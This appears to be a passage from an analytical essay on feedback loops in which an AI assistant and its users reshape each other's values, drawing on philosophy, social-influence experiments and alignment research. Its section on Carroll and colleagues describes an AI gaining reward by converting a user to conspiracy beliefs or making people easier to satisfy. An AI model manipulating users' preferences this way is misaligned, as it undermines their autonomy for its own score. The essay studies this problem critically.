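On Street's view, the Sharers can judge their rule only by values they already hold, and the loop may have shaped those values too. Greif makes a related objection called "wrong makes right". Suppose a person has five values and gives up two of them through bad reasoning. Different reasons may now follow from the remaining three, so the person's mistakes have helped determine what is right for them.

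The objection needs at least two mistakes to work fully. For Street, a value is correct if the person's other values support it, and those values would still support it after the person had wrongly given it up. But a further mistake could remove that support, and a loop could do this gradually. People might first come to care less about privacy while still wanting to be independent of their employers, which would give them a reason to protect their records. If the assistant later weakened their wish for independence, that reason would disappear too.

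A similar problem arises when people look back. Gary Jaeger argued in 2015 that Street's view can't make sense of a former Ku Klux Klan member who now condemns his earlier racism, unless his values at the time already counted against it. Hopster replies that if nothing the man valued then gave him a reason to reject racism, he would be confused to criticise his past self for missing one. This is hard to accept, because people who abandon a prejudice usually think it was wrong, not just inconsistent with their other opinions. If Hopster is right, a society that escaped a loop could be unable to say it had been wrong about privacy.

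Scrutiny also depends on which alternatives people can think of. *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden, 2018) discusses *schemas*, shared patterns of thought that people absorb from their society. A man from a culture of honour may answer an insult with a duel without ever considering a conciliatory reply. Schemas are hard to change, and they lead people to act in ways that reproduce the social structure the schemas came from. A Sharer could check all her values for consistency and never think of asking her employer to leave her records alone.

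A loop might even change what people accept as evidence. Street thinks reasons for belief also depend on a person's standpoint. Guardo imagines Shannon, who follows evidence to its conclusion unless the conclusion would make her severely depressed. If Street is right about belief, Shannon may not be making a mistake. The same may be true of people who have learned from an assistant to dismiss upsetting conclusions about that assistant.

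We could instead judge the loop by the values people held before it began. But other influences, perhaps parents, schools and advertisements, shaped the original weight of 60, and people may have learned something important since then.

### Sour grapes

In a fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster used this story in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people unconsciously adjust to fit the options they have. He distinguished this adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning through experience. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the options change back, whereas people tend to keep a preference they have learned.

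Suppose apps stop working for people who refuse to share their location, and these people decide that they never cared about keeping it private. If their concern returns when the apps later offer a choice, they probably stopped wanting privacy because they couldn't have it, which Elster calls sour grapes. But his account covers only some of what a loop can do, because an assistant's advice can change people's values without taking away any of their options.

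Later philosophers have questioned whether adaptation is a fault. Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing if the person endorses them on reflection. Someone who can no longer run and comes to love swimming isn't necessarily deceiving themselves. But people may easily endorse the values a loop has given them, since the loop can also shape the values they use when they reflect.

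Uma Narayan and Serene Khader warned against assuming that people who follow an oppressive custom have come to like it. These people may be making a bargain, as parents did when they bound their daughters' feet to get them married. Khader's account focuses on preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that the person would probably give up under better conditions. Her account can identify harmful values that people sincerely endorse, but it needs a standard of flourishing that doesn't come from their endorsement.

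### Does it matter how people came to hold a value?

Harry Frankfurt thought that a desire is a person's own if they identify with it, however they came to have it. *Historical* accounts of autonomy reject this. In Alfred Mele's 1995 example, Ann works hard at philosophy because of values she developed over many years. Her colleague Beth cares more about other things, until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now endorses hard work as firmly as Ann does. If Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth isn't, the difference has to lie in their pasts.

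The test John Christman proposed in 1991 is whether a person would have resisted a desire if they had paid attention to how it was developing and nothing had interfered with their ability to reflect.

A value isn't wrong just because an AI helped to spread it. Evolution, parents, teachers and friends influence everyone's values, so if influence were enough to discredit a value, we would have to give up all our values, including those we use to criticise the loop. But not all influences are alike. A good teacher gives pupils reasons and leaves them able to disagree, while Beth's brainwashers bypassed her judgment.

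The privacy loop is between the teacher and the brainwashers. People could read the assistant's advice and reject it, but they thought it reflected what the public valued. Some might have resisted if they had known the first respondents were unusually relaxed about their data. Others might not have been able to, since warnings about biased suggestions made no difference in Williams-Ceci's experiments.

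### Whose preferences should an AI serve?

Developers face this problem whenever they train an AI that can change what its users want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study it mathematically. Let $R_\theta(s,a)$ be the score that a person in state of mind $\theta$ gives to an AI's action $a$ in situation $s$. Training aims for the highest total score over time,

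$$\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t)$$

but if the AI can change $\theta$, the developer has to decide which state of mind provides the scores.

In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state of mind.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for doing nothing | Score for showing conspiracy theories |
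|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his ordinary state and the AI acts once a day for three days. If Bob scores each action according to his state of mind at the time, leaving him alone gets 30 points in total. Showing him conspiracy theories every day gets −100 points on the first day and 100 on each of the next two, for a total of 100, so the AI does better by converting him. If Bob scores all three actions according to his final state of mind, converting him gets 300 points and leaving him alone gets 30.

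Scoring everything by Bob's initial state of mind would protect him here. But if he was already a believer when the developer measured his preferences, the AI would keep him that way. Retraining might not help, because Bob would say he wanted to stay as he was.

Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same scores. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but encourage Diana, though encouraging her against her present wishes could also be paternalistic. A rule based only on the scores can't treat the two cases differently.

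Their case of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that relying on someone's initial preferences can also lead an AI to change them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI could motivate him to. Once he was a poet, he would hate it and would rate his life −10 in each period. An AI that served his initial preferences would still make him a poet and keep him one.

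Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment, which differ in whose preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person finally approves of it |
| The person's at the start | Early preferences can become locked in, and the AI may still change people, as with Derek |
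| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on them, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
| The person's right now, ignoring all later effects | The AI may still use clickbait, and can't plan ahead |
| One set that the developer considers correct | The developer has to know which set is correct |
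| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may judge the AI worse than inaction | The AI may be able to do nothing |

All eight either allow unwanted influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful in some cases, even though the paper assumes that the developer knows exactly what people prefer and how their preferences change, which no real developer does.

Carroll and colleagues suggest the framework could also cover a society's combined preferences. In the privacy example, a developer that relied on the public's final preferences would count the move from 60 to 52 as a success, while one that relied on the public's initial preferences would keep aiming for 60, even if people later learned something important about data leaks.

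### Steering one's own change

If we can't distinguish Bob from Diana by the scores, perhaps we can by how their preferences change. Nora Ammann takes this approach in *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. She calls a change of values illegitimate if something seriously impedes the person's ability to steer and correct it.

Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he listens closely and goes to concerts until he appreciates it. He could have stopped at any time. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love jazz. Finley watches more and more jazz videos because a recommendation system keeps suggesting them. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, but finds Finley's unclear. Nobody forced Finley to watch, yet the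 system mainly served the interests of the company that ran it and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

An assistant could cause illegitimate change without anyone intending it. Ammann suggests it might get better at predicting what a user wants to eat by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries. A commenter on the article objected that influence doesn't always make people more predictable, since clickbait can win a click now and make later behaviour harder to predict. The commenter also pointed out that good intentions wouldn't solve the problem, because even a benevolent company would have to specify which changes are legitimate.

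The privacy loop does badly by Ammann's standard. Anyone could stop using the assistant, but few people would know there was anything to correct. A person who did notice could protect their own values but couldn't stop the public average from moving. For the change to be legitimate, the public as a whole would need to be able to see where its values were heading and reverse the change.

Even then, 52 might be the wrong weight, because Ammann's criterion concerns how people come to hold a value, and people can freely develop a prejudice even with every chance to change their minds.

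## Which tests separate values that track something independent from values that only reinforce themselves?

Even a public that could see and reverse every change in its values might want to know whether those values respond to anything outside the loop. A value profile is *truth-tracking* if it settles where it does because of facts or reasons that don't depend on the loop's influence. Researchers could test for this by restarting the loop, disturbing it, comparing people inside and outside it, or studying how its values came about.

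### Starting from different points

A developer could run the loop several times, with different starting models and separate groups of users, and see whether every run settles on the same values. If the runs settle on different values, the outcome depends on the starting conditions.

Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because a few runs can easily miss an alternative. Suppose 90 per cent of starting points lead to one value and 10 per cent to another. Five runs from random starting points would all reach the more common value 59 per cent of the time. The starting points also have to differ from each other, and they may not differ enough if the initial models learned from the same internet text, because those models may share a slant.

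Even perfect agreement between runs rules out only path dependence. If all the groups share a prejudice, every run can end with it. Uneven feedback can also lead every run to the same distorted result, as it did when convenience overtook privacy from any starting point. In Wei and colleagues' model, with enough reference data, those data determine where every run ends.

Runs that agree with each other may still not have settled. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves that if feedback strength stays safely below 1, runs with different first models approach each other even while people's independent views keep changing. With a feedback strength of 0.75 and a signal that alternates between 0.1 and 0.3, every run ends up alternating between about 0.74 and 0.86. A developer who checked only whether the runs agreed would miss this continuing change.

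### Disturbing a settled value

A developer could also change a settled model's values, keep retraining it as usual, and see whether the old values return. With a signal of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.75, a model moved from 0.8 to 0.5 would return to about 0.78 after ten rounds.

If the values don't return to their earlier level after a disturbance, there may be nothing outside the loop holding them in place. In the first section's privacy example, the public and the model settled at 52. If a news story then raised the public's weight to 62, both would settle at 58 rather than return to 52.

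If a value returns after a disturbance, that shows only that it is stable against a disturbance of that size. In the payoff model of genital cutting, cutting spreads to everyone as long as more than 70 per cent of families practise it. If 20 per cent of families stopped, they would soon resume and the custom would pass the test, but if 40 per cent stopped, it would disappear. Both results depend on the marriage market and are not evidence about whether cutting is right.

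### Comparing people who use less AI

If a value depends on an assistant, people who use the assistant should hold it more often than people who don't. But people who avoid assistants may do so because they already care about privacy, so researchers would have to decide at random who uses one. Hunt Allcott and colleagues did this with social media in 2018 by paying some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These users learned less about the news and became less polarised on political issues. A similar study could pay some people to give up their assistants for several months.

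People who give up an assistant still talk to its users, read text that it helped write, and live with software designed for its users. Suppose the assistant has lowered its users' average weight on privacy from 60 to 50, and those users have lowered everyone else's from 60 to 56. Comparing the two groups would show a difference of only 6 points, although the assistant has moved its users by 10. If everyone else had followed the users to 50, the comparison would show no difference, so the test can miss an AI's influence when that influence has spread furthest.

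Researchers could reduce this spillover by comparing whole regions that get the assistant a year apart. They would have fewer groups to compare, though, and people in different regions still read the same websites. Surveys from before the assistant existed avoid spillover, but much else has changed since then.

### Estimating feedback from three models

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* shows how to estimate the feedback strength from three successive models. In its simplest version, each model's value equals the stable signal $s$ plus the feedback strength $b$ times the previous model's value. If the three models have values $m_0$, $m_1$ and $m_2$, then

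$$b=\frac{m_2-m_1}{m_1-m_0},\qquad s=m_1-b\,m_0$$

Suppose the values are 0, 0.2 and 0.35. The model moved by 0.2 and then by 0.15, so the feedback strength is 0.15 divided by 0.2, or 0.75. The independent signal is 0.2, and the resting point is $0.2/(1-0.75)=0.8$. After two rounds of retraining, the developer can calculate that the model is moving toward a value four times what people would express without its influence.

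This calculation relies on several assumptions:

- People respond in proportion to the model's value.
- The signal and the feedback strength stay the same in both rounds.
- Each model learns exactly what people express under the previous one, without sampling error.
- The model changes between the first two readings.

Because of the last assumption, the method can't work on a loop that has already settled unless the developer disturbs it first. Small errors also change the estimates a great deal when the loop is near its resting point. After ten rounds in the same example, the next three readings would be about 0.755, 0.766 and 0.775. If the last reading were 0.002 too high, the estimated feedback strength would be 0.93 and the estimated signal 0.07.

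The formula can give a resting point that retraining would never reach, even when the estimates are right. For example, readings of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 give a feedback strength of 1.5 and a resting point of −0.4, but feedback above 1 moves the model away from that point.

A drifting signal is a more serious problem. If people's independent views can change between rounds, the readings 0, 0.2 and 0.35 fit any feedback strength:

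| Feedback strength | Signal in the first round | Signal in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In the top row, the model has no influence, and people are becoming more concerned about privacy for their own reasons. More readings may not help. Suppose people are learning from experience that the right weight is 0.8, and close a quarter of the remaining gap each round. A model that simply copied them would produce the same readings as a loop amplifying a signal of 0.2.

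A developer could tell these cases apart by randomly assigning people to two groups and giving each group a slightly different model. Outside drift should affect both groups equally, so comparing them cancels it out. If the models differ by 0.1 and people's expressed values then differ by 0.075, the feedback strength is 0.75. Spillover between the groups would make this estimate too low.

### Planting a false signal

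Researchers can also mislead people about what others prefer and see whether they recover. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reports a later Music Lab experiment that, after an initial period, inverted the rankings in two worlds, so that the most popular song appeared last with the download count of the least popular one. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered. The false rankings also reduced total downloads.

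In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalysed the data and found more recovery than this suggests. The inversion swapped 24 pairs of songs, and in 20 of these it promoted the song that independent listeners liked less. In all 20 pairs, the better song then gained ground. The inversion had moved the best song to the bottom of the list, but among the second half of participants it got more downloads than the song that had replaced it, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended while many other songs were still recovering.

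A false lead lasts only if enough people follow it. Suppose 95 per cent of earlier participants seem to have chosen the worse option, but only 55 per cent of the next ones choose it. The lead shrinks, so it influences later participants less and keeps shrinking. Van de Rijt found this pattern in several older studies too. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people repeated an obviously wrong answer 37 per cent of the time when everyone before them had given it, but only 9 per cent of the time when one person had answered correctly.

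To see whether recovery would be complete, van de Rijt ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people. They answered up to seven two-option questions on subjects such as wallpaper, music and environmental policy. The option that people liked less when choosing independently started with about 93 per cent of the displayed votes, nearly all of them fake. About half of the first hundred people chose it, but by the end the better-liked option had won on all seven questions.

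But the worse option took over permanently on two of the seven questions in another version, where popularity also determined which options people saw. Each participant saw only the choices of two random earlier participants, and if both had chosen the same option, the computer chose it for the new participant too. An assistant that gives only the most popular answer is closer to this version, because its users may never hear of an alternative.

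These results weaken the case for lasting path dependence in Music Lab, where the worlds may have been moving closer together when the experiment ended. They are less reassuring about values, because participants didn't have to live with their choices and nobody punished them for disagreeing. The experiments also changed what people believed about others' tastes, whereas an assistant may change the tastes themselves.

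Recovery doesn't show that the original preference was right, either. Van de Rijt defines the better option as the one that people choose more often when they can't see what others chose. An option that people favored out of prejudice before the experiment would also count as better, and would recover just as a good song does.

### Can anyone predict how people will change their minds?

Someone who reasons well may expect to change their mind, but not in a particular direction. If they expect tomorrow's evidence to raise their confidence on average, they should already be more confident today. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. It follows from the same averaging rule that showed why a confession and a refusal can't both be evidence of guilt.

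He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test how language models reason. They measured a model's confidence $c$ in a claim at the start of its reasoning and the change $\Delta c$ that followed, and fitted a line to many such cases:

$$\Delta c=a+M\,c+\text{error}$$

The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. It should be close to zero if the model reasons well, and it is positive if claims that start with more confidence tend to gain more. With a score of 0.1, the average change in confidence at each step of reasoning is 4 percentage points higher for a claim that starts at 90 per cent than for one that starts at 50 per cent.

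The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, claims from a Reddit debating forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. Another language model judged how confident the reasoning was at each stage. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. The score averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the forum's value-laden claims.

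Higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were typically worse than answering 50 per cent every time. He and colleagues didn't find this link for papers, possibly because conference decisions are unreliable. They couldn't check it for value-laden claims, which have no agreed answers.

A model can reason well and still get a positive score, because if its first answers are too cautious, it may rightly become more confident as it reasons. A model that never revises its judgments gets a perfect score of zero, whatever those judgments are, and so would a public whose values had settled.

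Researchers could still apply the test to people who have recently started using an assistant. If these users reliably come to think that data leaks are rarer, and anyone who knew their existing beliefs could have predicted this, something other than sound updating is probably influencing them. The prediction must use only what the users already know, because a teacher who has evidence that pupils lack can often predict what they will learn.

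The test also suits factual beliefs better than values. Someone who listens to jazz every day may predictably come to love it without making any mistake.

### Did the change correct a known bias?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson looks at how people changed their moral views. We have reason to trust a change if it came from correcting a known bias, such as the tendency of powerful people to ignore those they harm. The Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) compares this approach to scientific inquiry, with experiments in ways of living and techniques for removing bias.

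*Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) finds that, in the American debate over slavery, traditional moral arguments such as the Golden Rule did little to overcome biases that came from power. Private conscience also achieved little in the case of the Englishman John Newton. According to University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about his part in the slave trade, and he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

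The British movement spread quickly from the late 1780s. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes pamphlets, sermons and images about the horrors of the slave trade, petitions from across the country, and a boycott of sugar grown by enslaved people. A conservative backlash to the French Revolution halted the movement for a time, but activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people revived it. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

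Much of the change in British views on slavery looks like the correction of a bias. Britons who had never seen a plantation learned what happened there, partly from formerly enslaved writers such as Olaudah Equiano. People who boycotted sugar acted against their own convenience, so self-interest doesn't easily explain their views. But the correction was incomplete. Parliament paid slave owners 20 million pounds in compensation and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

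Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that moral biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can help design and interpret the experiments. After slavery ended, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States each tried forms of free labour. Freed people fought over the terms, which helped determine what others understood by freedom.

The rise of abolitionism has other explanations. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown traces its timing to the circumstances that the American Revolution created. Industrial growth may also have strengthened groups with little stake in slavery. These explanations make it harder to show that correcting a bias caused the change, though they don't discredit abolitionism, since luck can determine when people hear good evidence. Abolition is also a poor test of whether the method could identify a moral improvement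 that we didn't already recognise, because most of us approved of it before we studied its causes.

People also have to agree on what counts as a bias. Slave owners could say that abolitionists were the biased ones because they knew nothing about plantations. Some of this dispute is about facts, such as who profited from slavery and who had listened to enslaved people. But the idea that enslaved people deserved a hearing is itself a moral judgment.

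Anderson's question has a fairly clear answer for the privacy loop. The fall from 60 to 52 began because the first respondents were unusually relaxed about their data, so it came from a new bias. If people had moved to 68 after hearing from victims of blackmail, they would have had better reason to trust the result. They could still have gone too far, because correcting one bias doesn't remove the others.

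### Debunking arguments

A *debunking argument* is an attempt to undermine a belief by showing that its cause had nothing to do with its truth. In an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, a pill makes people believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who learns that this pill is the only source of their belief no longer has a reason to hold it, even though the belief is true.

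Joyce and Sharon Street both applied this reasoning to evolution in 2006. Natural selection favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, such as caring for one's own children. Street argued that if moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those attitudes to also be correct.

Some critics reply that people can reason their way beyond the attitudes evolution gave them, as they do in mathematics. Street answers that moral reasoning has to start from other attitudes, which evolution has also influenced. David Enoch proposed in 2010 that there is no coincidence to explain, because if survival is at least somewhat good, attitudes that promote survival will often point toward what is good. But this assumes we know a moral truth, and Street's argument was meant to question how we could know any.

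Katia Vavova argued in 2014 that the debunkers also need moral assumptions. To show that evolution has probably misled us, they must have some idea of what is right. If they ask us to set aside all our moral beliefs, we can't judge whether evolution led us toward moral truth or away from it.

This reply is weaker against a debunking argument about an AI loop, because we need to set aside only the beliefs that the loop has influenced and can use our other beliefs to judge those. The cause is also much easier to trace. A developer's records might show that an unrepresentative sample led to the weight of 52. That would remove much of the reason to trust the number, but it wouldn't show that the number was wrong.

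### Replaying history with an AI in it

Researchers can't rerun history with AI in it, but Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) simulate something similar in *ProgressGym*. They collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and used them to adapt a language model to each of nine centuries. Each model stands in for the people of its century.

In a task called PG-Coevolve, an AI assistant learns from the stand-in for one century, and the stand-in learns from the assistant's answers. Then the stand-in trains on the next century's texts, and the cycle repeats. At each step, researchers measure the stand-in's values on 19 dimensions and compare them with those of the models for the actual centuries. The score gives extra weight to later centuries, so an assistant scores badly if it holds people to past values.

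The four methods that completed the task scored between 36.5 and 39.0 out of 45. Two followed people's current preferences, and two projected recent trends forward. The two highest scores, 38.6 and 39.0, came from one method of each kind. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins reflect historical changes in values only to a limited extent. All the stand-ins began as the modern model Llama 3, so even the thirteenth-century one had learned from modern text. The main results don't include a run without an assistant, so we can't tell how much any method slowed or sped up change.

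The scoring uses later history as the standard. It would reward an assistant in eighteenth-century Britain for hastening the acceptance of abolition, but it would also reward one in an earlier century for hastening the acceptance of the slave trade, if that came next. The task can show whether an AI slows the changes that happened, but we have to decide separately which of those changes were progress.

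### A prejudice that would pass

Suppose landlords were reluctant to rent to a minority long before AI existed, and no assistant has affected their views. Their reluctance would be the same whatever values the first model had, and it would survive a temporary change to the model. Landlords who use AI would be no more reluctant than those who don't. The estimated feedback strength would be zero, and a false report that most landlords had dropped the prejudice might have only a brief effect. Their Martingale Score would also be zero, because they never change their minds. Only Anderson's question, whether the landlords had ever listened to the people they turned away, would be likely to expose the problem.

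Suppose an assistant shows the landlords good evidence that these tenants pay their rent as reliably as anyone else, and they give up the prejudice. Comparing them with landlords who had never used the assistant would show that their new attitude depends on the AI. Most of these tests can reveal whether a value depends on AI, but dependence on AI doesn't determine whether a value is right.
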